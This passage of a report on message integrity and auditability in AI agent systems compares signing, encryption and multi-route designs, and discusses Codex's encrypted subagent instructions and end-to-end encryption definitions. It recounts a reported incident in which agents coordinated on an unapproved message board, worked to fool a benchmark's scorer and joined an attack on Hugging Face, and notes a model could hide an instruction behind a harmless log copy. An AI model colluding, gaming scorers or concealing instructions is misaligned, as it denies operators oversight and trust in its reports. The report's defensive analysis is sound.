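The evidence for these results is narrower than it may appear. The honest traffic included reordered fields and changed spacing on one relay, but not responses that arrive in pieces or that a router converts from one provider's format to another's. Conversion is a common reason for using a router. The researchers also ran the signing gateway themselves, whereas in ordinary use the provider would have to run it or sign responses directly. A relay operator that also supplies the agent software could supply a false key.

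Leaving prose unsigned makes sense for a coding agent that acts only on tool calls, but it works less well for agents that act on one another's sentences, because a relay could delete "the chairs must stack" from a reply without invalidating the signature. Some agents also run code that appears in the body of a response, and for those the canonical form would have to cover the body.

### Seven designs compared

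The sign-c paper compares seven ways of connecting an agent to a model by whether the agent can detect a rewrite, whether the relay can still choose among providers, and whether honest traffic survives reformatting.

| Design | Detects a rewrite | Relay can route | Survives reformatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection, no relay | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trusting the relay | No | Yes | Yes |
| TLS on each hop | No | Yes | Yes |
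| Inspecting content at the agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypting everything between agent and provider | Yes | No | Yes |
| Signing the whole response | Yes | Yes | No |
| sign-c | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Encrypting everything fails because it hides the name of the requested model, which the router needs to forward the request. Signing every byte of the response fails if a relay reorders a field. A test on 439 pairs of honest and altered APPS responses varied how much of each response was signed. Verification missed the attack when the signature didn't cover the executable fields, and it rejected honest responses that a relay had reformatted when the signature covered the prose.

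The table makes encryption look worse than it is. A sender can encrypt the body and leave the model's name readable, and sign-c has a separate layer that does this. With that layer on, the relay can neither read nor alter the body, so the design belongs with those in the previous section. With signatures alone, the relay can still read everything, as a router must if it chooses a model by the difficulty of the question.

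### How much of a response to sign

Other designs set different limits on what a relay may change. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signing the whole response in a standard canonical form of JSON, the text format that most model services use. Suppose a provider sends `{"price": 6000, "item": "chair"}` and a relay delivers `{"item":"chair","price":6000.0}`. Like A2A's canonical form, this one sorts the fields and removes the spaces. It also writes both numbers as 6000, so the signature remains valid.

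The client can bind the entire request, everything except certain fields, or only the fields it lists. The last option also records which listed fields were absent. Otherwise, a relay could add a setting the client had deliberately left out, and every field the client did send would still match.

Many services send a response in pieces as the model writes it. Guan chains the pieces together, because signing each one separately would not reveal that one had gone missing. The chain starts from a hash of the request, and each new value is a hash of the previous value together with the next piece. A relay that drops, reorders or splits a piece changes every later value, including the one the provider signs at the end. The agent can't verify the whole response until that last signature arrives, so it should wait for it before doing anything it can't undo. The provider can add signatures along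 the way to confirm the part received so far.

Two Internet-Drafts from August 2026 avoid canonical forms. *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) has the provider sign the exact text of the model's reply, along with the model's name and the time. This covers the prose that sign-c leaves out but not the rest of the response, so a relay could alter a tool call in a separate field without breaking the seal. Four days later, *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) changed the design to cover the whole response body. That protects tool calls, but a relay that rewrites the JSON, even harmlessly, breaks the seal.

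One advantage of signing exact bytes is that sender and receiver can't disagree about how to compute a canonical form. The sign-c results suggest that this advantage doesn't make up for the broken signatures where relays routinely reformat messages. Email has had the same problem with mailing lists, which break signatures by adding to a message.

The later draft also includes a hash of the request. Flores requires the client to report a mismatch but not to refuse the response, because intermediaries often add instructions, tool descriptions or retrieved documents for ordinary reasons. Under sign-c, changing a signed part of the request is an error. The two designs therefore differ on whether a router that adds a system instruction has done something wrong.

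### Letting a relay add but not remove

A sender might allow only certain additions. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that may insert text from a pre-approved collection but may not delete, replace or reorder anything the client wrote. The collection is kept secret because its prompts may be commercially valuable. The router instead publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the contents without revealing them, and an independent auditor who has seen the contents endorses the commitment.

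For each request, the router produces a zero-knowledge proof that the model received all the client's messages in order, with additions only from the approved collection. A zero-knowledge proof lets the client verify a statement without revealing the data behind it. The provider then signs a certificate that ties its response to the request it received. The client checks that the proof and the certificate refer to the same request.

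The provider needs only 3.84 milliseconds per certificate. On a large server, the router's proof about its additions takes 4.24 seconds on average, and a further proof that it chose an eligible model takes 21.92 seconds. Much of this work happens while the model is answering. A 28.68-second turn takes 4.08 seconds longer if the router chooses a model each time, and 0.11 seconds longer if it keeps the same model throughout a conversation.

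The guarantee depends heavily on the auditor, because added text can change a request's effect without removing any of its words. An instruction to recommend a sponsor's chairs would pass the proof if the auditor had allowed it into the collection. Yao and colleagues also assume that providers are honest and do not collude with the router. Text that a model writes on the spot, such as a summary, would need a different kind of proof.

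### A majority vote in place of keys

All these designs need someone to manage signing keys. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a heavy burden for agent systems, which run across many organisations and tend to leak what is in their context. It proposes instead sending the same message over several routes, such as different gateways or message brokers, and accepting the version that most routes deliver.

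The sender puts the finished message into a canonical form and computes its hash. With five routes, three carry the full message and its hash, and two carry only the 32-byte hash. The receiver accepts a hash if it arrives on at least three of the five routes, then takes the message from a route whose full copy matches that hash.

Suppose the buyer's agent sends the chair order this way and an attacker controls two routes. The attacker can change £6,000 to £16,000 and compute a new hash to match. But the false hash arrives on only two routes, while the true one arrives on three. At least one of the three full copies is unaltered, so the receiver can recover the order without asking for it again. If the attacker controls three routes, the false hash has the majority and the receiver accepts the false order.

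Ordinary faults use up the same safety margin as attacks, because a route that fails to answer still counts towards the five. One compromised route and one broken one do no harm, since three honest reports remain, but if a second route breaks, only two honest reports arrive and the receiver rejects the order.

The number of routes matters less than who runs them. Five routes through one provider give no protection against that provider. If three providers carry two, two and one of the routes, the honest routes will still have a majority if any one provider turns hostile, but not if two do. Lun and colleagues conclude that no single provider, region or administrative body should carry more than half the routes. They acknowledge that two providers may resell the same infrastructure without the customer knowing.

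In the paper's tests, attacks always succeeded when the attacker held at least half the routes and never succeeded otherwise. According to the paper, this result follows from the design and mainly confirms that the software works as intended. All the simulated routes shared one backend, so the experiments didn't test the assumption that the whole scheme depends on, which is that real-world routes fail independently.

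Lun and colleagues also compared MIRROR with a language model that judges whether each message looks tampered with. In one deployment, the judge used 35 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the undefended system, while MIRROR used no extra tokens. In another set of tests, the judge blocked 44.2 per cent of harmless outputs in the worst case, with an agent framework called CAMEL, and none with another framework, AutoGen. Lun and colleagues don't report how much delay MIRROR adds or any tests comparing it with signatures. They recommend signatures wherever an organisation already has keys in place.

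MIRROR also fits only part of the case for readable relays. It shows the full message to three relays when one would have been enough, so the buyer reveals the delivery address to two more relays to protect the price. It also needs identical bytes on every route. Sending the same question to a model through five routers would usually produce five differently worded answers, so the model provider would have to generate one answer and send out the copies itself.

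### Signing inside one company's systems

A company that runs the agents at both ends can start signing messages without waiting for anyone else. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* advises customers to have the sending agent sign each message and the receiving agent check the signature before acting on it. It recommends this because agents often leave messages for one another in queues, where TLS no longer protects them.

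The agents ask a central key service to create and check signatures, so they don't need to hold private keys, which partly addresses the worry about agents leaking their context. An attacker who controls an agent could still make it request a signature on a false message. AWS suggests alarms for unusual requests, such as a signing request from an agent that should only check signatures. It also recommends separate keys for each trust zone, a group of agents with the same level of trust, so that one stolen key doesn't compromise the whole system.

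AWS considers TLS with authentication "typically sufficient" for agents that talk directly to each other within one trust zone. It recommends signing when messages cross a trust boundary, pass through intermediaries or need to remain verifiable after delivery. It also tells customers to encrypt stored messages, but the queue service does the encryption itself and so handles the plaintext. The queue can therefore read a signed message, but the signature exposes any change, which is close to the position in this section.

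### Whether model providers sign their responses

A customer can't sign on behalf of a model provider, and no major provider appears to sign its responses yet. Liu and colleagues reported in April 2026 that none enforced cryptographic integrity between client and model. In August, Flores knew of no provider that signed its responses, and said the public register of keys that the draft relies on did not exist. Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), revised in October, still describes provider signatures as something users are waiting for.

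The open-source package *llm_sign* lets anyone who runs a compatible model service sign responses with the certificate they already use for TLS. It also supports a known, pinned key. Its client can accept both signed and unsigned responses, which makes adoption easier, but the developer must decide how to handle missing signatures. If the developer accepts unsigned responses, a hostile relay can avoid the check by removing the signature.

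A signature takes a few milliseconds, so computing time can't be the obstacle. The reason is more likely commercial. In *Sign Your Outputs*, a personal blog post, meawoppl (2026) argues that a signature makes an answer more valuable to users but earns the provider nothing extra per query. It may even reduce sales, because people can share a signed answer instead of asking again. This seems more plausible for answers to general questions than for an agent's tool calls, which are rarely useful to anyone else.

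Signing also gives the customer lasting proof of which model the provider claimed to use. As Flores stresses, a signature doesn't prove that the named model did the work, but it can be used as evidence against a provider that signs a false name. Yao and colleagues expect honest providers to sign to protect their reputations, since a router can currently pass off a cheap model's answer as an expensive one's.

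*Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from these incentives. It argues that detecting bad routers won't be enough, and proposes introducing existing cryptographic tools in phases, each of which benefits its adopters immediately. A proof of concept works with LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, and keeps the router useful with what the paper calls acceptable overhead. The sign-c team similarly argues that signatures protect a provider's own users from the day it starts signing, even if its competitors don't follow.

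## The case for keeping agent messages readable to operators

A signature can prove that an order for 400 chairs came from the buyer's agent, but it can't show why the agent ordered 400 when its owner had asked for 40. Finding out requires reading the messages that the agents in the buyer's pipeline sent one another. On this view, the pipeline's operator, the person or company that runs the agents and answers for what they do, must be able to read those messages.

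Operators routinely need to read agent messages to debug. Suppose a coding agent hands part of a job to a subagent, and the subagent deletes a file it should have kept. Either the coding agent gave the wrong instruction, or the subagent misread a correct one. The delete command looks the same in both cases, so the developer has to read the instruction to know which agent to fix. An auditor trying to find out months later why a payment went wrong needs to read the agents' messages for the same reason.

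Messages can also reveal misconduct that no single agent's behaviour would. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. The agents also worked together on ways to fool a benchmark's automated scorer, and some risked failing their own task by joining experiments to gather information for the rest. Someone watching only one of those agents might have mistaken its part in an experiment for poor work. But because the message board was unapproved, an operator who kept only approved messages readable would have missed the coordination.

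The objection that readable relays require the sender to trust strangers is weaker for agent messages, because the operator chose the agents, gave them their data and will bear the consequences of their mistakes.

### How Codex delegates a task

OpenAI's coding tool Codex is a case where operators lost this access. The Codex program edits files and runs commands on the user's machine, while the language models run on OpenAI's servers. For a large job, the main agent can start subagents, such as one to revise an interface and another to write the tests. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI merged a change that encrypts the instructions passed between these agents. According to *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* (2026), a developer's article, the change shipped three days later in version 0.138.0.

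*Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) describes the path an instruction now takes:

1. On OpenAI's servers, the main agent's model writes a task for a subagent.
2. The Responses API, the interface through which Codex reaches the models, encrypts the text of the task.
3. The API sends the ciphertext to the user's machine. Codex stores it in the session log but has no means of decrypting it.
4. Codex starts the subagent by sending the same ciphertext back to the API.
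5. The API decrypts it and gives the plaintext to the subagent's model.

The subagent then carries out the task, and its commands run on the user's machine. Before the change, a user could read messages in the log such as "Review the authentication changes and report regressions," but the log now holds an unreadable string instead. The encryption covers new tasks, follow-up tasks and other messages to an agent. The user can still see which tools the subagent called, what commands it ran, what code it changed and what result it returned.

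### The complaint and the reported failures

On 13 June, Ignat Remizov (2026), chief technology officer at the payment service Zolvat, filed a bug report, *Regression*, on Codex's public issue tracker. Remizov complained that the change had removed the readable audit trail.

Whether Codex encrypts instructions between agents depends on the model. In mid-July, *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.5 as encrypting them, while Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, still used the readable format. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reported that OpenAI had apparently switched GPT-5.5 back. Codex has a setting that should turn encryption off, but it had no effect for Sol and Terra because OpenAI's configuration for those models took precedence. Users who wanted readable instructions therefore had to choose the weakest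 GPT-5.6 model or override OpenAI's configuration, and a later update might break the override.

According to The Decoder, several developers also reported handoffs that failed because the API could not decrypt the task, sometimes even when both agents used the same model. Encryption makes such a failure harder to recover from, because a user who has only the ciphertext cannot give the task to another subagent by hand and has to ask the main agent to write it again.

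### What OpenAI has said about it

OpenAI gave no reason when it made the change. It responded to the complaint by saying that the protocol "remains under development", according to an article in the trade publication InfoWorld cited in *The Encrypted Delegation Problem*. As of 24 July, OpenAI had given no timeline for restoring a readable record, according to the same article.

Outsiders have guessed at several reasons for the encryption. One is that OpenAI wants to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's output. Instructions from a strong model to its subagents would be useful training data. Another is privacy, since OpenAI doesn't have to store state in plaintext on its servers if the client carries it in encrypted form. A third is integrity, because a user's machine can't alter a task unnoticed if changes to the ciphertext are detectable.

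Preventing distillation is the most plausible of the guesses because it explains why the user should be unable to read the task, but OpenAI has not confirmed any of them. Privacy and integrity don't explain this, because a readable copy on the user's disk would put nothing on OpenAI's servers, and a signature would reveal changes while leaving the text readable.

As of late November 2026, OpenAI's guide for developers building their own multi-agent applications defines an "agent message" as an item that carries an encrypted message from one agent to another. The feature is in beta, so the format may change. It is available with GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and every GPT-5.6 model, so a developer who uses it can't avoid the encryption by choosing Luna.

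The developer can see who sent each message, who received it and what the subagent is called. The sample code in the guide also prints the text that subagents produce, labelled by agent. But the API does not offer summaries of the models' reasoning in this mode, which removes another clue to why an agent delegated a task. OpenAI hides the text that the models write for one another, although the guide prints in full the standing instructions that OpenAI adds for every agent.

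### The user as the blind relay

In ordinary encrypted messaging, the people who use a service hold the keys and the company that runs it does not. Codex reverses this.

| | Signal or WhatsApp | Delegation in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Where messages are readable | Users' devices | OpenAI's servers |
| Who carries the ciphertext | The provider | The user's machine |
| Who cannot read the messages | The provider | The user |

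*The Encrypted Delegation Problem* says that this is not end-to-end encryption in the conventional sense, because OpenAI can read the instructions. It is end-to-end in a narrow technical sense, because the endpoints are the main agent's model and the subagent's model, and the relay between them can't decrypt the messages. But both endpoints are on the provider's servers, and the relay belongs to the person the agents are working for, whose files are at risk if an instruction is bad.

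Codex also uses encryption in the usual way, to shut out a third party with no stake in the work. *Noise Protocol Relay Channels in Codex CLI v0.141* (2026) describes a channel for running commands on a remote machine, where the intermediary sees only ciphertext. The same technique can protect users or exclude them, so users learn little from being told that a product encrypts messages "end to end" unless they also know who controls the ends.

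### Reasoning returned as an opaque block

Codex users were already carrying ciphertext they could not read. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers generally keep the full text private, but the model may need that reasoning on the next turn. Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that Codex resends the conversation history with each turn. The server therefore doesn't have to store the conversation, but the client has to carry everything the model will need, including the hidden reasoning in encrypted form.

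Providers solve this by encrypting the reasoning and sending it to the client, which returns it unchanged. Similarly, when a conversation grows too long for the model, OpenAI's server replaces the earlier part with a shorter encrypted version, in a process called compaction.

*Codex Is Still Open Source* distinguishes these older blocks from the new one. Reasoning records how a model reached its own answer, whereas a delegated task tells another agent what to do. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because hidden reasoning also leads to actions. But a company would normally expect to see an order given to an employee, even without access to the manager's thoughts.

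### Tying a ciphertext to its context

The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, examined the encrypted reasoning blocks that OpenAI and Anthropic return. The servers rejected any block that had been altered, but they accepted unaltered blocks outside the session that had produced them, even in a different customer's account. OpenAI's server also accepted them with a different model. In some tests, the model's answer showed that it had read the contents.

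Green infers that each provider probably protects all customers' reasoning with a single key. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation. By 11 August, a group of European researchers had developed the idea into a working attack.

The servers could evidently tell that a block was genuine, but they did not check that it belonged to the conversation it arrived in. Other designs for agent messages guard against this mistake. Signatures in the sign-c scheme cover the session and turn, and Chapman's draft has the receiver check that an order's signer is also its sender.

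Encryption can include such a check. Standard authenticated encryption accepts "associated data", which stays outside the ciphertext but must be identical when the server decrypts the block. If the server encrypts a block with the customer's account number as associated data, decryption will fail in any other account. Tying a block to one conversation is harder for a server that keeps no record of sessions. The server could use a hash of the conversation so far, which the client resends anyway, but then any edit to the earlier conversation would make the block impossible to decrypt.

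Green advises against letting blocks work across sessions or accounts. The tests concerned reasoning, so they don't show whether Codex's delegated tasks have the same weakness. If they do, the consequences could be more direct, because the API might accept a task from one job in another. The subagent would then receive a genuine instruction for the wrong job, and the user could not detect the mistake by reading the instruction.

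### Keeping a readable copy

Remizov proposes keeping the encryption but having the main agent send each task twice, once as ciphertext for the subagent and once as plaintext for the user's log. Codex would refuse to delegate a task if the readable copy was empty, and would limit the two copies together to 8 KiB, roughly 8,000 characters. Remizov published a modified version of Codex in which users can choose encrypted delivery, encrypted delivery with a readable copy, or plaintext.

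This would recover the full instruction if the copy is accurate. However, the main agent's model writes both versions, and the user can't decrypt the encrypted one to check that they match. This may not matter much for debugging, since a model that makes an ordinary mistake will probably make it in both. It matters a great deal for detecting misconduct, because a model trying to conceal an instruction could write something harmless in the log. OpenAI's server could solve this problem by copying the text it encrypts and signing the copy. The user would then have to trust OpenAI, but no longer the model. Either kind of copy would make the tasks available for distillation again, so OpenAI may well refuse both if that is its concern.

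The problem is much smaller for an operator that runs its own agents. Its software decrypts each message at the endpoint and can log exactly what the agent received. If the message is signed, the log can keep the signature too, so an auditor can later check that nobody has edited the text. The operator has to trust that software to record everything. It also has to protect the log, because a thief who stole it could read all the messages that encryption had protected in transit. Secrets such as the payment token in the chair order should stay encrypted even in the log.

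Codex users can try a cruder version now. *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* suggests telling the main agent to write a one-line summary to a file before it delegates anything, but says the model may not always comply.

### Giving an auditor a key

A sender can also encrypt each message so that an auditor can read it but the relays can't. The sender usually encrypts the message once under a random key, then encrypts that short key separately for each reader. Including an auditor therefore adds only a little data, even to a long message. Where agents already use Messaging Layer Security, the operator can instead add the auditor to the group as a member that only reads, and the other members will know it is there.

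An auditor's key can decrypt every message in full, so nobody has to keep a plaintext log. A message broker can store the ciphertext for years, and the auditor can decrypt it if there is a dispute. This suits a company that wants its compliance staff to have the means to investigate but doesn't want every engineer with access to the broker to read customers' addresses.

The company has to trust the auditor not to read messages without cause and to keep the key safe. Anyone who steals the key can read the whole archive, including old messages that forward secrecy would otherwise have protected. Separate keys for each trust zone, which AWS recommends for agent messages, would limit the loss to one zone. The sender can also cheat by giving the auditor a key that doesn't open the message. The relays wouldn't detect this, so the auditor should regularly open a sample of messages instead of waiting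 for a dispute.

OpenAI could apply this to Codex by also encrypting each task to a key the customer holds. A bank would then have its audit trail without readable tasks appearing in every developer's log. This would reduce the risk of distillation only as far as OpenAI trusts the bank, though a contract could cover the remaining risk.

### Recording actions instead of messages

Another reply is that operators need to know what agents did, not what they said. Codex still logs commands, tool calls and file changes. In describing how it runs Codex internally, OpenAI lists logs of agent activity among its controls, along with limits on what agents can run and which networks they can reach.

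Action logs have an advantage over both alternatives because they don't depend on the model's account of itself. The software that runs the commands writes the log, and in Codex that software is open source and runs on the user's machine. Such a log may be all the operator needs to restore a deleted file or find out whether data left the company.

An action log is much less helpful for assigning blame. It shows that a subagent deleted a file, but not whether the main agent told it to. It also reveals the problem only when the command runs, whereas someone who reads a bad instruction can stop the subagent before it acts. OpenAI can decrypt the instructions, so it does not have to rely on action logs as much as its customers do.

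### Readable records that are wrong

Operators who keep every message in plaintext can still be misled about who sent it. In *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, Alaskar (2026) tested Connexin, an open system that runs each agent in its own container and sends all their messages through a relay. The relay checks whether each message is allowed and writes it to an audit ledger. The relay blocked all 500 attempts by a compromised agent to bypass it or break its routing rules.

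But the same agent succeeded in all 600 attempts at other attacks, including impersonating another agent, reading or intercepting its messages, and reading the ledger. When the agent impersonated another, the relay recorded the message under the false name, so an investigator would have found a complete, readable record with the wrong agent listed as the sender. Connexin had passed its own verification tests.

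Alaskar then built a relay that identifies the sender by a credential issued to each agent and ignores the name written in the message. It blocked all 1,200 attempts in the full set of attacks. It added a median of 0.53 milliseconds to a short message, compared with 0.29 for the original relay. An operator can therefore reliably tell which agent sent a message with almost no extra delay, but has to trust the relay that checks the credentials and writes the ledger.

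Plain text may also be hard to understand. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) recounts a Guardian report on simulated towns run by the New York AI company Emergence. The agents developed their own shorthand, and used one phrase, "the ledger remembers", more than 5,000 times to warn that others would consult the record. People who read the transcripts could not understand much of the conversation at first. This is a second-hand account of an unusual experiment, and coding instructions are probably easier to follow. Still, an operator who keeps the messages may need time, or another model, to understand them.

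### Whether the law requires a readable log

Critics of Codex's encryption have pointed to Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically so that people can trace what the system did. *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* argues that missing instructions "may constitute a compliance gap" for banks, hospitals and other regulated users.

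The duty to log events applies to high-risk systems, and the article doesn't show that a tool for writing software is one. Even for a high-risk system, the duty doesn't obviously require logging the text of every message between agents. A log of when each subagent started and what it did might be enough.

Organisations can also set stricter rules for themselves. Alaskar writes that governance in clinical research requires a trustworthy record of which agent did what. A hospital that interprets this to include the instructions each agent received would need a system that lets it read them, whether or not the law requires it.

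## The case that an agent which rewrites messages is an endpoint, not a relay

A fourth position holds that the translating agent in the chair order is an endpoint. The earlier positions disagree about what a relay may do, but they all count this agent as one. The translator reads an English order, works out what the buyer wants and writes a new order in the supplier's language. On this view, it receives one message and sends a different one, which makes it an endpoint of both, so encryption between the buyer and the supplier could not have covered it.

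The argument has four steps:

1. End-to-end encryption protects a message until it reaches the parties entitled to read it.
2. An agent that interprets a message and issues a new one has to read the first message, so it must be one of those parties.
3. A chain of such agents is therefore a series of separate conversations, each with its own ends.
4. Encryption has no effect on what an agent does between one conversation and the next, so any protection there has to come from something else.

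The conclusion is largely right about encryption, but the argument gives too little reason to think that an agent that needs to read a message is entitled to read it.

### The IETF's attempt to define an end

Engineers at the IETF have tried and failed to agree on what an "end" is. The Internet-Draft *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, 2023) describes an end as something that sends or receives messages, and usually does both. Other systems on the path may help deliver the messages but are not ends. Depending on the context, an end may be a user, a device kept with the user, or a set of devices the user controls.

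On its own, this wording would make the translator an end, but it would also make a mail server one, since a mail server receives messages and sends them on. The draft therefore requires that the application function only for the end user and not for any other entity, even one that claims to have the user's consent. It also bars third parties from reaching the content through an end point of their own, even one that operates under the user's identity.

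A program that scans private messages for banned content has to interpret them, much as a translator does, yet under the draft its access violates what users expect of end-to-end encryption. So needing to read a message can't be enough to make an agent an endpoint. If it were, a model router could become an endpoint by adding a feature that needs plaintext, such as summarising old conversations to save money, whether or not its customers wanted summaries. The second step works only for an agent that the sender, or someone acting for the sender, has chosen to read the message. The translator qualifies because the buyer's own orchestrator chose it.

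The draft also leaves open how far an end extends. During the IETF's last call for comments in October 2022, Levine (2022) asked on the mailing list whether webmail could count as end-to-end encrypted, since a server that decrypts mail for a user might be part of the user's endpoint. Levine had accounts at Protonmail, at Gmail and on a server whose hardware and software Levine controlled, and wanted a rule for deciding whether the answer was the same for all three. Agents raise the same difficulty, because the term "the buyer's agent" covers both an agent that runs entirely on the buyer's machine and one that sends everything it reads to a model on another company's servers.

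Hallam-Baker (2022), in the same discussion, pointed out that when Alice writes to Bob, Bob may be her lover, her customer support agent or her broker. Only the lover is an endpoint in his own right. Alice wants another support agent to take over if Bob becomes unavailable, and the law in most jurisdictions requires a record of a broker's conversations. Hallam-Baker concluded that Bob's employer "isn't really a third party" to these conversations.

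Most software agents resemble the support agent. The buyer is dealing with the chair supplier and doesn't care which copy of the supplier's agent reads the order. The natural end is therefore the company, which can contain several agents. If the buyer's company runs both the orchestrator and the translator, a message between them never leaves the buyer's end. This helps the operators in the previous section, who want to read what their own agents write. It also makes the third step less general, because a chain of agents becomes a series of separate conversations only where it crosses between organisations.

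The draft expired in December 2023 without becoming a standard. A later version, published outside the IETF by Knodel, Celi and colleagues (2023), drops the user from the list of possible ends and leaves only devices. It is then hard to say whether an assistant built into a phone is part of an end, because it is inside the device but may work partly for the phone's maker. *On End-to-End Encryption* (Hale and Komlo, 2022) treats "endness" as a property that a system needs in addition to encryption. That seems right, because a cipher can keep out everyone who lacks the key but can't show that the right parties hold it.

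### Whether an assistant is part of its user's end

A more workable test applies to one piece of content at a time. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) defines a third party to a piece of content as anyone who is neither its sender nor its intended recipient. If Alice asks Hal, a cloud assistant, about the weather, the company that runs Hal is not a third party to her question, because she addressed it to Hal.

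Suppose Alice then asks Hal to summarise a message from Bob. Hal's company is the proper recipient of Alice's request, but under the same definition it is a third party to Bob's message, because Bob sent that message to Alice. The same assistant can therefore be both an endpoint and an outsider within a single exchange. Similarly, if the buyer's agent attaches an employee's confidential complaint about back pain from the old chairs to the chair order, the translator is an endpoint for the order but not for the complaint.

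Knodel and colleagues consider an assistant compatible with end-to-end encryption if it processes messages on the user's device. If it processes them elsewhere, third parties must be unable to see or use the content without breaking encryption, and the content must be used only for that user's requests. They also recommend that assistants in encrypted apps stay off until the user turns them on. By these standards, an agent that sends readable messages to an ordinary cloud model is not part of its user's end. *AI Assistants*, a summary by some of the same researchers (De Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues), accepts that consumer devices could run only lightweight models at the time of writing, so harder requests had to go to the cloud.

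A company can give permission for its own data, so it may reasonably decide that a hosted model is part of its endpoint, but it can't make that decision for a customer or supplier who wrote to it in confidence.

### An endpoint for some fields only

A good objection to the claim that a rewriting agent must be an endpoint is that it may be one for only part of a message. The translator needs to read the request for stackable chairs but not the payment token, and it doesn't need to translate numbers. The buyer's agent could encrypt each field separately for the agents that use it. The translator would then be an endpoint for the free text and a forwarding relay for everything else.

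| Part of the order | Translator | Supplier's agent | Payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for chairs that stack | Endpoint | Endpoint for the translation | No access |
| £6,000 limit | Relay | Endpoint | Endpoint |
| Delivery address | Relay | Endpoint | No access |
| Payment token | Relay | Relay | Endpoint |

Designers often overestimate how much an intermediary needs to see. Hallam-Baker first designed a messaging service that delivered mail to readable account addresses, then realised that it could use an identifier derived from the account's public keys and never see the address. WhatsApp restricts access by whole message instead of by field. Meta's assistant can join a group conversation, but according to Knodel and colleagues it can read only messages that mention it and direct replies to them. Everything it reads goes to Meta's cloud, and as of early 2025 Meta could use those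 queries for training.

The reply reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the translator is still an endpoint for the sentence it translates, and that sentence may contain the door code. An orchestrator is harder to restrict than a translator, because it may need to see the budget, the deadline and the request together to divide up the work. Still, the reply gives good reason to classify an agent as an endpoint or a relay separately for each part of a message. A designer who classifies the translator as an endpoint for the whole message will give it the payment token unnecessarily.

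### What carries over when an agent writes a new message

The cryptographic chain breaks at the translator. Translation invalidates the buyer's signature, so the translator has to sign the new order itself, and it encrypts that order under a different key. The new signature is accurate, because the supplier receives the translator's statement of what the buyer wants, and the supplier can hold the translator responsible for that statement.

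But the buyer still has an interest in the translated order. Knodel and colleagues treat anything computed from protected content, except its length, as protected content. A translation or a one-line summary therefore needs the same protection as the original. If the translator also sent its version to an advertiser, the buyer would object as much as if it had leaked the English text, even if the translator called this a separate conversation.

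Some technical protection can also survive rewriting by an agent. If the buyer signs the £6,000 limit as a separate field, that signature stays valid when the translator rewrites the rest. AgentCrypt's software wrapper goes further by encrypting everything the agent produces. The agent reads plaintext, as an endpoint does, but can't choose who reads its output. The fourth step is therefore too strong, because encryption can limit where an agent's output goes, even though it can't ensure that the agent translates "stackable" correctly.

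### New readers in encrypted chats

Encrypted messaging apps already face the problem described in the fourth step. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (January 2025) that end-to-end encryption protects data only until it is delivered. After that, the participants or their devices can share the decrypted message with anyone.

Green distinguishes this technical guarantee from what users think they were promised. A phone could receive a message securely and then upload the plaintext to servers that its maker can read. The encryption would have worked as designed, but a company that had told customers it couldn't read their messages would have to explain why it now could. Someone other than the user might even make the decision, because one member of a group chat could turn on a service that uploads everyone's messages.

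In November 2025, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, described the same situation as a threat to the app's existence. In *Signal's president warns AI agents are a threat to the internet's security*, Whittaker told Nolan (2025) that an agent that organises someone's life would need their Signal contacts and messages, and that such access "really nullifies our reason for being". The article also reports Meta's position that its assistant cannot read messages unless users explicitly send them to it. That doesn't answer Whittaker's main complaint, which was about agents built into the operating system, because such an agent can read an app's messages even if nobody sends them to it.

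Apple and Google have since released assistants that can read what is on a phone's screen, and in November 2026 Signal began blocking them. *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that on iOS 27, Signal prevents screenshots inside the app, so Siri has no image of the conversation to read. On Android, Signal turns on its own screen protection when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Pogorelec tested the feature by taking a screenshot and got a Signal logo on a white background. The protection is on by default (*Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, Klosowski, 2026), but users can switch it off.

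The assistants read messages after Signal had decrypted them for display, as TechSpot's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default* (2026) points out, so none of this involves a change to Signal's encryption. Signal has had to control access on the device instead, which depends on the operating system. According to Pogorelec, Signal accepts that an agent could still find messages in the phone's files. It cannot reliably block screenshots on a Mac because Apple doesn't provide documented tools for doing so. Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give every app a documented way to refuse AI access to its screen content, files and notifications.

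The sender has less control than the recipient. Signal's block works only on the phone where it is switched on, so Bob can turn it off on his phone and let an assistant read what Alice wrote, whatever her settings are. Alice can't tell when this happens, as CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* notes. According to the same article, Google gave Gemini access to WhatsApp on Android by default in July 2025, and many users learned of it only from an email. Bob may therefore have given an assistant access to Alice's messages without deciding to.

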